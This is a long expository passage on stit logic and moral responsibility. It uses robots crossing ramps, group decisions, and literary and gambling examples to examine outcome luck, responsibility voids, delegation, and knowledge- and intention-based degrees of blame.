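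Some defenders of outcome luck will not accept this. According to *The Problem of Moral Luck*, people ordinarily believe that a reckless driver who kills deserves more blame than one who doesn't, which goes beyond having more to answer for. But it is hard to say what the extra blame would be for, since the distinction already covers the death and the two drivers were equally reckless. Broersen's conclusion therefore seems right about how much blame the drivers deserve, as long as we don't take it to mean they are answerable for the same things.

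### Whose probability?

All the probabilities in Broersen's logic are the agent's own beliefs. His drunk driver knows that he is taking a risk, but real drunk drivers are often sure that they are safe. If one of them puts the chance of hitting someone at 0.001, he does not violate a prohibition on taking a risk of 0.1. Getting drunker makes it easier for him to comply, because he becomes more confident that he is safe. We might blame him for his earlier choice to start drinking without planning how to get home, but it still seems wrong to say that his driving was morally in order.

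Broersen distinguishes three probabilities that might matter: the agent's own, the objective chance, and the one that a normal person would have believed in. He leaves the relation between them to future work. They can disagree about who took too great a risk. Suppose three robots, each forbidden to take a risk of breakage of 0.1 or more, cross different ramps:

| Robot | Its own estimate | A reasonable estimate | Objective chance |
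|---|---|---|---|
| disregards its moisture sensor | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| meets oil that nobody could have detected | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| has a fault that exaggerates every risk | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If we judge each robot by its own estimate, only the third violates the rule. If we use a reasonable estimate instead, only the first does, and if we use the objective chance, the first and second do.

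The reasonable estimate is the best test of whether a crossing was careless. The first robot had the information it needed, and the second could not have had it. The agent's own belief matters for a different criticism. A person who thinks there is a 0.3 chance of injuring someone and goes ahead anyway shows disregard for others, even if the danger was imaginary. Criminal lawyers similarly separate recklessness, where someone is aware of the risk, from negligence, where they should have been. Under a special principle, a jury that finds the overconfident drunk negligent may treat him as though he had been reckless.

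Objective chance is relevant when we want to know what an agent contributed to an outcome. Streit provisionally interprets the probabilities in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* as objective chances. On one of his definitions, an agent is responsible for A if and only if A occurs and the agent had another option that gave A a lower chance. Two earlier relations are special cases. The definition gives the deliberative stit when the agent's actual choice gave A a chance of 1, and the condition that the agent could have prevented A when the alternative gave A a chance of 0.

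Streit's definition avoids a weakness of that condition. Even if a tile might fall on the crate while the robot waits, waiting makes a breakage much less likely than crossing fast. So the robot is responsible if the crate breaks after a fast crossing. It is also responsible if the crate breaks after a slow crossing, because waiting would have been safer still. This second result is acceptable if "responsible" means that the robot contributed to the breakage, but too harsh if it implies blame.

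In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) describe a patient who needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has had an empty stomach for at least eight hours, and a mistake in the chart hides that he ate a full meal an hour before he was admitted. The anaesthetist relies on the chart, and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that she is causally responsible for the death but not culpable, because her belief that his stomach was empty was justified, though false.

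Broersen's earlier logic can't directly represent the anaesthetist's mistake about the meal, because its probabilities cover only what other agents are choosing now, and the meal is in the past. The newer logic assigns probabilities to moments and histories, so an agent can be wrong about what has already happened. An agent then ought to see to whatever results from every option that has the highest expected value according to the agent's own beliefs. Given what the anaesthetist believed, this requires her to give the anaesthetic.

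If we go by the objective chance, and suppose that postponing the operation would have been safer, she is answerable for the death on Streit's definition. If we go by what she believed, or by what it was reasonable to believe, she took no improper risk. She should be asked what happened, and pointing to the chart is a good answer. It would be a poor answer if the patient had mentioned his lunch to her on the way into the theatre and she had forgotten. Her own belief would be the same in that case, so to blame her for forgetting, we have to go by what it was reasonable to believe.

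## Several agents, and agents who direct other agents

So far the robot has mostly acted alone, and the ramp or the weather has determined whatever its choices left open. In practice, a second robot may be using the same ramp, a foreman gives the orders, and a designer chose the program months ago. The outcome then depends on several agents' choices, and one of them, all of them together or nobody may be answerable for it.

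### Independent choices

The independence of agents requires that any combination of options at a moment, one from each agent, share at least one history. Belnap and Perloff borrow a picture from the mathematician John von Neumann, in which one agent picks the row of a grid and another picks the column. With three rows and four columns, independence means that none of the twelve cells is empty. Balbiani and colleagues show that the logic of the Chellas stit for exactly two agents is the logic of such grids.

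The argument for the condition is that one agent's choice cannot take away another agent's option at the same instant. Belnap and Perloff test this on a case from *The Three Musketeers*. Porthos can use the friends' few coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there is not enough money for both. They argue that if Porthos can guarantee repayment whatever Athos does, then Athos cannot guarantee the meals, because he needs Porthos to cooperate. They think a real counterexample would be as strange as the correlations in quantum mechanics, where distant events are each undetermined yet always match.

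Sergot writes that he does not understand what the independence condition is for and has found no convincing justification for it. People sometimes suggest that it ensures that the agents' acts can always combine. He answers that this requires only some combination to be possible, whereas independence requires every combination to be possible. The definition of a choice supports his answer. On any history h, each agent's actual choice contains h, so the actual choices always have a history in common, even without independence.

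Suppose robots a and b stand at a doorway too narrow for both:

| | b goes through | b stays |
|---|---|---|
| a goes through | impossible | only a is through |
| a stays | only b is through | both are still outside |

One cell is empty, so independence fails, although some outcome is always possible. The reply about the coins applies here too. Neither robot can guarantee getting through while the other might be in the way, so each robot's option is to drive at the doorway. Both can do that at once, which fills the empty cell, as in Sergot's finer model of a doorway. But he warns that extra detail doesn't always have this effect. He also mentions robots that share a power source and robots joined by a wire that doesn't stretch.

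Part of the disagreement is about how long a step in the model lasts. Belnap's choices happen at a moment, while one of Sergot's transitions may last long enough for one robot to block the other. Independence is plausible for momentary choices, because it takes time for one robot to affect another. A model with longer steps can violate independence and still describe the robots accurately, but its groups of transitions then record what each robot ended up doing, which may be more than was in that robot's power. If we always describe an agent's options as what it can do whatever the others are doing, independence becomes a rule for describing options rather than a discovery about agents.

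### What a group sees to

A group G's choice at m/h is the set of histories common to all its members' choices there. The Chellas stit for groups, [G]A, is true at m/h if and only if A is true on every history in that set. The deliberative version also requires, as before, that A was not settled.

Suppose a gangway can bear one robot but collapses under two. Robots a and b wait at opposite ends, and each chooses at the same moment whether to drive on or hold back:

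| | b drives on | b holds back |
|---|---|---|
| a drives on | the gangway collapses | it stands |
| a holds back | it stands | it stands |

If both drive on, a does not see to the collapse, because its choice is the whole top row and the gangway stands in one of those cells. The same is true of b and the left column. The pair's choice is the single cell in which the gangway collapses, so the pair does see to it. Each robot could also have prevented the collapse by holding back. With C for "the gangway will collapse", all of this is true at once:

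¬[a]C ∧ ¬[b]C ∧ [{a, b}]C ∧ ◇[a]¬C ∧ ◇[b]¬C

A group sees to everything that any of its members sees to. If a holds back and b drives on, the pair sees to it that the gangway stands, although b did nothing to keep it up. Belnap and Perloff therefore define a strict joint stit, which requires that no smaller group sees to the outcome. The pair strictly sees to the collapse when both robots drive on, but it never strictly sees to the gangway's standing. If both hold back, each sees to it alone that the gangway stands, so neither is essential to the pair. Belnap and Perloff would not call either robot a free rider, because they reserve that term for an agent who is essential to no group that sees to the outcome, such as b when only a holds back.

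The distinction matters for what we ask of groups. When the Queen sends her ladies-in-waiting to fetch her diamonds, she presumably doesn't mind if one of the women is unnecessary, so her order needs only the plain form. A prohibition needs the plain form even more. Suppose an officer advises four friends not to spend more than 6,000 livres, and one of them, Porthos, spends more than that by himself. On the strict reading, the four have not seen to the overspending, since Porthos alone was enough, so they have followed the advice.

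An order to a group can also be unclear about who must carry it out. Suppose the foreman wants one of two robots, a and b, to clear the gangway. He might oblige a to clear it or oblige b to clear it. He might instead oblige the pair to see to it that the gangway is clear, or oblige the pair to see to it that one of them clears it alone. If the robots clear the gangway by together lifting an obstacle that neither could have moved alone, they meet the obligation to see to it that the gangway is clear, but not the obligation to see to it that one of them clears it alone. Belnap and Perloff use a similar example, about two servants and a burial, to argue that a theory of obligation needs joint stit sentences.

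### Responsibility voids

On the stit account, then, the collapse belongs to the pair and to neither robot. This looks like a responsibility void, which Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, define as an outcome that results from several people's acts but for which none of them is responsible. They hold an individual morally responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

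- The individual is a minimally autonomous agent, able to plan and to tell right from wrong.
- What the individual did was causally relevant, by the NESS test.
- The individual had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome in this way.

By these conditions, there is no void in the gangway case as long as people are driving the machines, because each driver's act was needed for the collapse and each driver could have refrained.

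Braham and van Hees give a better example of a void. Two friends have arranged to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Each one's choice contributed to the failure, but neither had an option that was less likely to lead to it. A comparison with the two robots whose weights land on a crate together shows how the cases differ:

| Outcome | Does either agent alone see to it? | Does the pair? | Could either alone have prevented it? |
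|---|---|---|---|
| both robots drive on and the gangway collapses | no | yes | yes |
| the friends miss each other | no | yes | no |
| both weights land and the crate breaks | yes, each does | yes, but not strictly | no |

One could reply that the friends who missed each other should have agreed on a place beforehand, when either could have rung the other. But in some cases there may be no such earlier choice. Two cyclists who have never met might swerve into each other on a path with no rule about sides. Braham and van Hees compare a void to a "loophole in our morality", but that seems too harsh here, because if neither cyclist could have done any better, nobody has escaped a judgment they deserved.

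The political philosopher Philip Pettit found apparent voids in committees. Suppose three engineers must decide whether a robot may cross the ramp, and the rules allow a crossing only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions:

| | Is the ramp dry enough? | Are the brakes sound? | Is the crate well packed? | So may it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first engineer | yes | yes | no | no |
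| second engineer | yes | no | yes | no |
| third engineer | no | yes | yes | no |
| majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Everyone opposes the crossing, and the committee approves it. If the crate then breaks, Pettit's view is that no individual is responsible.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider conclusions of this kind too quick, and their three conditions show why. Each question passed by a single vote, so every engineer cast votes that were necessary for approval. Each could also have blocked the crossing by answering no to every question. All three are therefore responsible, provided it was reasonable to answer insincerely to stop a bad result. If they had a duty to answer honestly, they had no reasonable alternative, and none of them is responsible. The fault then lies in the voting rule, and whoever adopted it could have chosen otherwise.

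Braham and van Hees prove that, within a large class of procedures, any procedure without voids must allow fragmentation unless one person can force any outcome they like. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a department chooses between Alice and Ben, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not of a man, while a member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both. Fragmentation seems worth accepting to avoid voids, because we already have to specify which outcome we are asking about when we use a stit sentence.

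Finding a responsible member doesn't always end the complaint. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses cases such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, where individuals were responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. The three conditions determine whether someone is responsible, but not how much responsibility there ought to be in total.

### Can one agent see to another's act?

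Suppose a and b choose at the same moment, and a's choice guarantees that b sees to A. Then A was already settled, because independence makes [a][b]A equivalent to □A. In the grid, a's row crosses every one of b's columns, so each of b's options guarantees A.

On the deliberative reading, no agent sees to what is settled, so "a sees to it that b sees to A" is never true when a and b are different agents choosing at the same moment. Belnap and Perloff prove the corresponding result for the achievement stit.

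Chellas considers it "bizarre" to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something, and gives a chain of command as an example. He suggests reexamining independence, which even Belnap has called a "fierce constraint", and perhaps dropping it.

But dropping independence would still not let a commander see to it that a soldier sees to A, because the commander gives the order before the soldier obeys. Suppose the commander chooses at nine and the soldier at ten, when it is still open whether A will happen. All the histories through the moment at ten belong to a single choice of the commander's, since nobody can choose between histories before they divide. A fails on some of those histories, so the commander's order did not guarantee A, or that the soldier would see to A. This argument doesn't use independence, and Chellas could have drawn it from his own proof about the order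 of witnesses.

Without independence, the nested sentence can be true only if both choices belong to the same moment. In the first table for the doorway, if a goes through, the only possible outcome is that b stays. Staying also counts as b's own doing, because b could have gone through. So a sees to it that b sees to it that b stays. Sergot describes a similar case of two cyclists, one of whom always copies the other's swerve. If the model treats both swerves as one step, the leader brings it about that the follower brings about the follower's own swerve. If the follower reacts one step later, the follower has only one option by then, so the leader alone brings about the follower's swerve.

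But an agent can see to it that another does *not* see to something. In the novel, Count de Wardes kidnaps Madame Bonacieux, which guarantees that she misses an appointment. He can do this because he acts first and removes her options.

Belnap and Perloff accept that everyday sentences like "the Queen saw to it that d'Artagnan fetched her diamonds" are often true, and look for something else that the first agent guarantees:

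- An obligation. The Queen's order sees to it that d'Artagnan is obliged to fetch the diamonds. They argue that the point of an order is to create an obligation, and not, as other philosophers had said, to try to get someone to act.
- A forced choice. Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that Monsieur Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or goes back to his cell. The Cardinal guarantees that Bonacieux will see to one of the two, without guaranteeing which.
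- A high probability. The maid Kitty behaves in a way that makes it very likely that d'Artagnan will seduce her.

For the last case, they would keep probability separate from the stit operator, whereas Broersen later built it in.

None of these substitutes implies that the second agent performed the action. The Queen's order creates the same obligation even if d'Artagnan ignores it, but in that case she did not see to it that he fetched the diamonds. So we have to add that he did fetch them. The Queen did not guarantee that the combined statement is true, which is the right result, because part of it was up to him.

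### Delegation over time

Suppose that a designer sets up a robot at nine and it reaches the wet ramp at ten. Say that the robot has a real choice about an outcome at ten if the outcome is still open then and at least one of the robot's options would settle it. The designer seems to face a dilemma:

1. If the robot has a real choice about the outcome at ten, the designer's choice at nine did not guarantee which way it would go.
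2. If the designer's choice did guarantee the outcome, it was settled by ten and the robot had no choice about it.

Both claims follow from the tree, by the argument about the commander. But an outcome can belong to neither the designer nor the robot. If the robot crosses fast and slips, neither saw to the breakage, because it still might not have happened after both had chosen.

The designer and the robot can also see to different things. The designer might make it impossible for the robot to enter a wet ramp but let it choose whether to wait on the left or the right. The designer then sees to it that the crate stays intact, and the robot sees to where it waits.

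The second claim depends on what we mean by a choice. If the program fixes what the robot does for every sensor reading, the robot has only one option at ten, although the weather may still affect which readings it gets. On a conditional account of ability, however, the robot could have waited, because it would have done so if its planner had ranked waiting higher. In this sense, the robot can have a choice about something the designer guaranteed. The designer's guarantee holds on either view, so the robot's "choice" does not excuse the designer.

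A missing guarantee also does little to excuse a designer. Troquard counts anything that makes choices over time as an agent, including processes that choose at random. A designer could therefore make a robot that drives off the side of the ramp unless a one-in-a-million random draw makes it wait. When the crate breaks, the robot has seen to it that the crate breaks, since driving off was certain to break it. The designer has not, because the robot might have waited, but nobody would accept this as a defence.

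The form has trouble with agents who choose in sequence, because it attributes the whole outcome to the last choice that makes the difference. Suppose that b drives on to the gangway at nine and stays there, and that a decides at ten whether to drive on too. If a does, it guarantees the collapse and sees to it alone, even though b put the same weight on the gangway. When the two chose at the same time, they saw to the collapse together. Belnap and Perloff leave joint action by successive choices for later work.

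The weaker relations give a better account of the designer's part. Suppose that she can install a speed limiter, or a lock that keeps the robot off wet ramps, or neither:

| What the designer installs | What the robot can do at ten | Highest chance that the crate breaks |
|---|---|---|
| neither | cross fast, cross slowly or wait | 0.2 |
| speed limiter | cross slowly or wait | 0.05 |
| lock | wait | 0 |

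If she installs neither and the robot crosses fast and breaks the crate, she did not see to it that the crate broke. But she could have prevented the breakage with the lock, and she saw to it that the robot would be able to cross fast. If she installs the limiter, she sees to it that the chance of breakage will be at most 0.05 whatever the robot chooses. This is a strict guarantee about a chance instead of a result. After an accident, we can ask her specifically why she left the limit where it was.

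### Acting through another

An old legal maxim says that whoever acts through another acts himself (*qui facit per alium facit per se*). Chellas expresses it in stit logic as the principle that if a sees to it that b sees to A, then a sees to A. The principle follows in his 1969 theory because whatever b sees to is the case, and agents see to the consequences of what they see to. It also holds for the achievement stit, but only vacuously when a and b are different agents, because, given independence, no agent ever sees to it that another agent sees to something.

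To apply the maxim "he who acts through another acts himself", we have to weaken both halves. "Acts through another" could mean that a gives b a task and b carries it out, and "acts himself" could mean that a is answerable for the result as if a had produced it. The Queen is then answerable for the journey d'Artagnan makes on her orders. She isn't answerable in this way if he ignores her orders and robs a bank instead, although we might still question her decision to trust him.

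The difficult cases are those in which the result was not part of the task. Suppose a foreman tells a robot to deliver a crate across a wet ramp as quickly as possible, and it crosses fast and breaks the crate. The risk of breakage came with the speed he asked for, so it seems fair to apply the maxim to the breakage too. If he had told the robot to cross slowly and a fault made it cross fast, the question would be who was responsible for the fault.

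Forced choices need separate treatment because the person who imposes one may not care which option the other takes. If Bonacieux agrees to spy on his wife, the Cardinal has to answer for making prison the only alternative, and Bonacieux still has to answer for agreeing. Chellas notes that his principle makes both agents see to A, and the weaker version should likewise make another agent answerable without excusing anyone. For example, a soldier who carries out a criminal order has committed the act, whoever gave the order.

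## Knowledge, intention and duty

Stit formulas describe only an agent's options and what each leaves open, so they can't distinguish between agents who do the same thing but differ in knowledge, intention or permission. A cook who unknowingly seasons a soup with a dose of poison that is certain to kill sees to it that the guest dies, just as a deliberate poisoner would. A clerk who leans on a switch by accident may see to it that a whole floor loses its lights. A demolition worker sees to it that a wall falls, but nobody asks him to explain himself, because the owner hired him to knock it down. To decide whether an agent is answerable for what it saw to, and what would be a good answer, we also need to know what it knew, what it intended and what it ought to have done.

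Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, adds operators for all three to the Chellas stit.

### Knowingly seeing to it

A situation is a pair m/h of a moment and a history. For each agent, the model groups together the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. KA, "a knows that A", is true at m/h exactly when A is true in every situation in the same group as m/h. Agent a knowingly sees to it that A when K[a]A is true.

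Ramírez Abarca imposes two conditions on the groups. First, an agent can't tell apart two histories in its own present choice, so it knows only what that choice guarantees. A robot that crosses the wet ramp fast therefore can't know that the crate will break, even on h2. Second, if an agent can't tell two moments apart, every history through one must have an indistinguishable counterpart through the other. Otherwise the agent could work out from its options which moment it was at.

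The condition about the agent's own choice makes KA equivalent to K[a]A. If agent a knows that A, it knows that it knows this, and it can know only what its choice guarantees. So a robot that knows the ramp is wet counts as "knowingly seeing to it" that the ramp is wet. This is the Chellas stit's known problem with settled facts, and we need a separate condition to remove it.

### Intention

In this logic, an agent's intentions are those it has at the moment of acting. Each is a set of situations compatible with what the agent knew before it chose. For a robot that knows the ramp is wet, an intention to deliver the crate is the set {m/h1, m/h3}. The formula IA, "a intends that A", is true if and only if A is true in every situation in at least one of a's non-empty intentions. An agent intentionally sees to A when [a]A and I[a]A are both true.

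Ramírez Abarca requires an agent's intentions to form a topology. This means that the collection of intentions contains the empty set, the set of all situations left open, the overlap of any two of its members, and the union of any number of them. He also requires any two non-empty intentions to overlap, so that nobody intends both A and not-A. Agents must also know their own intentions.

It follows that agents intend whatever they know to be an unavoidable result of what they intend. A standard counterexample is a man who has never heard of anaesthetics and goes to have a tooth filled. He expects pain and puts up with it, but he doesn't intend it. If he knows that every filling at this dentist's hurts, then on Ramírez Abarca's definition he does intend the pain, because he is in pain in every situation in which the tooth gets filled. Ramírez Abarca denies that logics of intention must always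 avoid this result, but the result makes "a's purpose is that A" a poor reading of IA. A better reading might be "a's purposes commit it to A".

### What the best options have in common

John Horty's account of duty, from 2001, gives each history a number for how good it is by whatever standard is in question. An agent with finitely many options ought to see to A just in case all its undominated options guarantee A. Ramírez Abarca explains dominance with two gamblers, Nikolai and Dolokhov, who each lay a coin on a table at the same time. The house pays them as follows:

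| | Dolokhov lays heads | Dolokhov lays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai lays heads | 10 | 5 |
| Nikolai lays tails | 9 | 4 |

Whatever Dolokhov does, Nikolai does better with heads. But heads may bring only 5 and tails may bring 9, so heads does not beat tails in every possible comparison. Horty therefore compares options column by column, where each column is one combination of the other agents' choices. One option dominates another if, within every column, each of its histories is at least as good as each history of the other option, and the reverse is not true. Heads dominates tails, so Nikolai ought to see to it that his coin lies heads up.

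In the crate example, suppose a delivery is worth 10, an intact crate at the foot of the ramp 5 and a broken crate 0. In the original tree the robot is the only agent, so there is only one column. A crossing at either speed may bring 10 or 0, and waiting brings 5. No option dominates another, so the robot has no duty to prefer one speed to the other. If we add Nature as an agent that decides how safe the ramp is, the slow crossing is never worse than the fast one and is better when the ramp is safe only at low speed. The slow crossing then dominates the fast one, so the robot ought to see to it that it doesn't cross fast. Whether the robot has this duty therefore depends on whether we model Nature as an agent, which many people would consider a technicality.

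Waiting and crossing slowly are both undominated in this larger model, and they would still be undominated if losing the crate were a thousand times worse, because dominance does not depend on how likely each result is or how much better one result is than another.

### Horty's coins

Three puzzles of Horty's show what goes wrong if we simply combine this ought with K. In the version from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), one agent lays a coin on a table and hides it. Another agent, whom we can call Ann, then bets on heads, bets on tails or declines to bet.

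Suppose the coin lies heads up and Ann bets on heads. Her choice guarantees that she wins, and she could have chosen otherwise, so she sees to it that she wins. But she doesn't know this, because she can't tell her situation from one in which the coin lies tails up and the same bet loses.

A correct bet always pays 10 and a wrong one nothing. The puzzles differ in what Ann gets for declining. For each, we can ask what she knows that she ought to do:

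- Declining pays 5. Wherever the coin lies, the correct bet is her only undominated option, and it is a bet. So she knows that she ought to bet, although betting may leave her with nothing and declining is sure to pay 5.
- Declining pays 10. The correct bet is just as good as declining, so it is not true that she ought to decline, and she can't know that she ought to. Yet declining is plainly the sensible thing to do.
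- Declining pays 0. She knows that she ought to win, but this is no help to her, because she has no way of knowingly winning.

Ann doesn't know the position of the coin, but the ranking of her options depends on it. To fix this, Horty ranks types of action, such as "bet on heads", across all the moments that Ann can't tell apart. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen don't use types. They match betting on heads when the coin is heads up with betting on heads when it is tails up because Ann can't tell the two apart. One option *subjectively* dominates another if it is at least as good at every moment that the agent can't tell from the present one, and the reverse is not true. An agent subjectively ought to see to A if every subjectively undominated option guarantees A at all those moments. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call Horty's original ought the objective one.

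When declining pays 5, no option subjectively dominates another, so Ann has no subjective duty to bet. When declining pays 10, it is never worse than a bet and may be better, so she subjectively ought to decline. When declining pays 0, both bets subjectively dominate it, so she subjectively ought to bet. But she has no subjective duty to win, because neither bet guarantees a win.

### Which ignorance excuses

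Ramírez Abarca and Broersen start from the idea that agents deserve to be excused for failing in a duty if they lacked the knowledge it required. For example, a doctor ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but we should excuse one who doesn't know how. Distinguishing an objective from a subjective ought lets us say which duty the excuse applies to. If an agent objectively ought to see to A, at least one of its options guarantees A, though it may not know which. If it subjectively ought to see to A, it knows it has this duty and can knowingly fulfil it.

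Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as the water rises, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the correct shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would drown all ten, and blocking neither would drown one. The rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft, but they have no subjective duty to do so. If they block neither and a miner drowns, they have a good excuse, because nothing they knew required them to gamble. If they gamble and happen to pick the correct shaft, Ramírez Abarca would give them less praise than if they had also had a subjective duty to block one.

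An agent who has a subjective duty to do something, but no objective duty to do it, has a much weaker excuse for not doing it. Suppose Ann would get 10 for declining, but she bets on heads and loses. She can say that her bet would have been as good as declining if the coin had been the other way up. But she knew she ought to decline and knew how to do it, so she would need another reason for betting.

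Ramírez Abarca therefore treats a failure as most serious when the agent had both a subjective and an objective duty, less serious when it had only the subjective duty, and least serious when it had only the objective one. If the agent had neither duty, and no duty to bring about the opposite, it deserves neither blame nor praise for the outcome.

### Causal, informational and motivational responsibility

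Broersen's three categories of responsibility come from his study of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal lawyers look for. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it was the author of the outcome, informationally responsible if it also acted knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it also acted intentionally. Ramírez Abarca gives each category an active form, for what the agent saw to, and a passive form, for what it failed to prevent:

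| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| causal | [a]A ∧ ◇[a]¬A | A ∧ ◇[a]¬A |
| informational | K[a]A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A | A ∧ K¬[a]¬A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A |
| motivational | K[a]A ∧ I[a]A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A | A ∧ K¬[a]¬A ∧ I¬[a]¬A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A |

The passive causal formula holds if the agent could have prevented the outcome A. The passive informational formula also requires that the agent knew it was leaving A possible and could knowingly have ruled it out. Each category implies those above it in the same column, and the active form in each row implies the passive one.

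The last condition in every formula is that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite. Ramírez Abarca calls this a policy of leniency towards blameworthy agents, but under it the robot that waits also gets no credit for the intact crate, because it had no sure way of breaking the crate. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2022) uses formulas without this condition. In those formulas [a]A is enough for causal responsibility, so everyone is causally responsible for the ramp being wet. Requiring only that A was not settled, an option Ramírez Abarca mentions, would avoid both results.

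Suppose now that an agent had a duty to see to A. It earns praise if it is responsible for A and blame if it is responsible for not-A. The degree is low if only the causal category applies, middle if the informational one does too, and high if all three do. Ramírez Abarca's example is a driver who should stop while schoolchildren cross the road:

- High: she drives on knowingly and intentionally.
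- Middle: a gunman in the car will shoot her family unless she drives on, and she does.
- Low: someone has secretly altered the car so that the brake pedal makes it accelerate, and she presses the brake.

Praise works similarly. A basketball player who passes the ball as instructed, but only because his coach would otherwise drop him from the team, deserves less praise than one who wanted to carry out the plan.

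The gunman example conflicts with Ramírez Abarca's definition of intention. The driver presumably intends to save her family, and she knows that they will survive only if she drives on. She drives on in every situation that belongs to her intention, so by the definition she intends to drive on, and the degree is high. To get the middle degree, we need a logic in which people don't intend everything their aims require. Hein Duijf, among others, has proposed one.

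The order of the degrees is also doubtful. Suppose a man fires into one of two closed sheds, hoping his enemy is inside, and kills him. He saw to the death and intended it, but he didn't know he was bringing it about, since the enemy might have been in the other shed. Only the causal category applies, so he counts as less blameworthy than the driver whose family is held at gunpoint. In the 2022 version, motivational responsibility doesn't require knowledge, so that category also applies to him. But Ramírez Abarca and Broersen still rank intention without knowledge below knowledge without intention. It would be better to let either knowledge or intention raise the degree.

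*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives axioms for the whole system and proves them sound. Whether they are complete is an open problem.

### The crate, with a wet reading and a dry one

To apply the categories to the crate, we need a duty, so suppose the site has a rule that robots must wait if the ramp is wet and cross if it is dry. A history is worth 10 if the robot follows the rule and 0 otherwise. The ramp is in fact wet, so waiting is the only undominated option, and it guarantees that the crate won't break. The robot therefore objectively ought to see to it that the crate doesn't break, whatever its sensor readings are.

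The robot crosses the ramp fast, slips and breaks the crate. In this example, the robot knows how fast it is going, its wheels always hold on a dry ramp, and its moisture sensor sometimes reports a wet ramp as dry but never a dry ramp as wet.

If the sensor reported a wet ramp, the robot knew the ramp was wet, so its subjective duty was the same as its objective one. It knew that crossing left a breakage possible, and it could knowingly have ruled one out by waiting, so it is causally and informationally responsible in the passive form. Motivational responsibility also requires that the robot intended to leave a breakage possible. Its only goal may have been to deliver the crate, but it couldn't do that across a wet ramp without leaving a breakage possible. The definition therefore counts this as intended, and the degree of blame is high. The case is like that of the dentist's patient, and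 the middle degree seems fairer unless the robot was aiming at the damage.

If the sensor reported a dry ramp, the robot could not tell its situation from one in which the ramp really was dry and a fast crossing was certain to keep the crate intact. So the robot didn't know that it was leaving a breakage possible, and only the causal category applies. It also had no subjective duty to wait, because waiting follows the rule only on a wet ramp.

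| | Sensor reports "wet" | Sensor reports "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| objective duty to keep the crate intact | yes | yes |
| subjective duty to keep it intact | yes | no |
| causally responsible for the breakage | yes | yes |
| informationally responsible | yes | no |
| motivationally responsible | yes, by the definition of intention | no |
| degree of blame | high | low |

The results for the crossing differ from those for the breakage. In both cases the robot knowingly and intentionally saw to it that it crossed, and it could knowingly have waited. All three categories apply to the crossing even when the sensor reported a dry ramp, and the robot's only excuse is that it had no subjective duty to wait. If the crate had arrived whole, the robot would have to account only for the crossing.

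### An agent that is simply wrong

An agent described by the operator K knows everything that follows from what it knows, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. So the robot with the dry reading knows that it doesn't know the ramp is dry. This fits a robot that distrusts its sensor, but a robot misled by a bad reading would think it knew the ramp was dry.

We need beliefs, which can be false, to describe a misled agent, as in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's case of the anaesthetist. If the robot was sure of its dry reading, crossing had the highest expected value by its own beliefs. On their account, the robot did what it ought to have done. This is a stronger defence than saying it had no subjective duty to wait.

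For a machine, we can also give K a more modest meaning by counting two situations as indistinguishable if they would give the machine the same inputs and stored data. KA then means that the information in the machine rules out not-A, whether or not its program ever draws that conclusion. In this sense, a robot "knows" that the ramp is wet even if the reading that shows this is in a log that its planner never reads. This is a strange use of "know", but it helps engineers because they could have made the planner read the log.

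### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

Some agents are ignorant because they chose not to find out. Suppose that at nine o'clock the robot can test its moisture sensor or skip the test. Testing guarantees that it will know at ten whether the ramp is wet, and skipping guarantees that it won't. The robot knows this and skips the test.

If we evaluate the formulas at nine, the robot is informationally responsible for its ignorance at ten. If it had a duty to run the test, it is to blame for that ignorance, but this doesn't increase its blame for the broken crate. At nine it had no option that guaranteed an intact crate, since it could still have crossed the ramp after a successful test. At ten it didn't know that the ramp was wet. It is therefore only causally responsible for the breakage, just like a robot whose sensor had a fault that no test could have found.

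We can distinguish the two robots by replacing what the agent knew with what it would have known had it made the checks it should have. The robot that skipped its test would then count as knowing that the ramp was wet, and would be informationally responsible for the breakage. This resembles judging a risk by a reasonable estimate instead of the agent's own, and it has the same drawback. Someone has to decide which checks an agent should make, because the tree of choices doesn't specify them.

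### Can a machine intend anything?

Ramírez Abarca counts computer programs and robots as agents, and describes agents as goal-directed systems whose activity comes with mental states. The definition of IA uses only sets of situations, so it can apply to a crate-carrying robot even though critics will deny that the robot has mental states. If the robot's planner stores a list of goals, we can take its intentions to be the sets of situations in which it meets those goals. We can then check that the goals are compatible and that the program has access to them, as the definition requires.

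Other machines have no such list. A controller may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, or engineers may have trained it by trial and error. A fast crossing is consistent with a goal of delivering the crate, saving time or even breaking the crate, so we can't infer the machine's intention from what it did. It is better not to use the motivational category for such a machine. The causal and informational categories still apply, because they depend only on its options and its information.

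When a robot has a list of goals, the operator is useful even to people who think it makes no sense to blame a machine. If the robot broke the crate because its sensor misread the wet ramp as dry, it needs a better sensor. If it knew the ramp was wet and crossed to save half a minute, its engineers need to change how it weighs speed against damage. If breaking the crate was one of its goals, they need to find out who gave the robot that goal.

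## Specifying and checking what an autonomous system must see to

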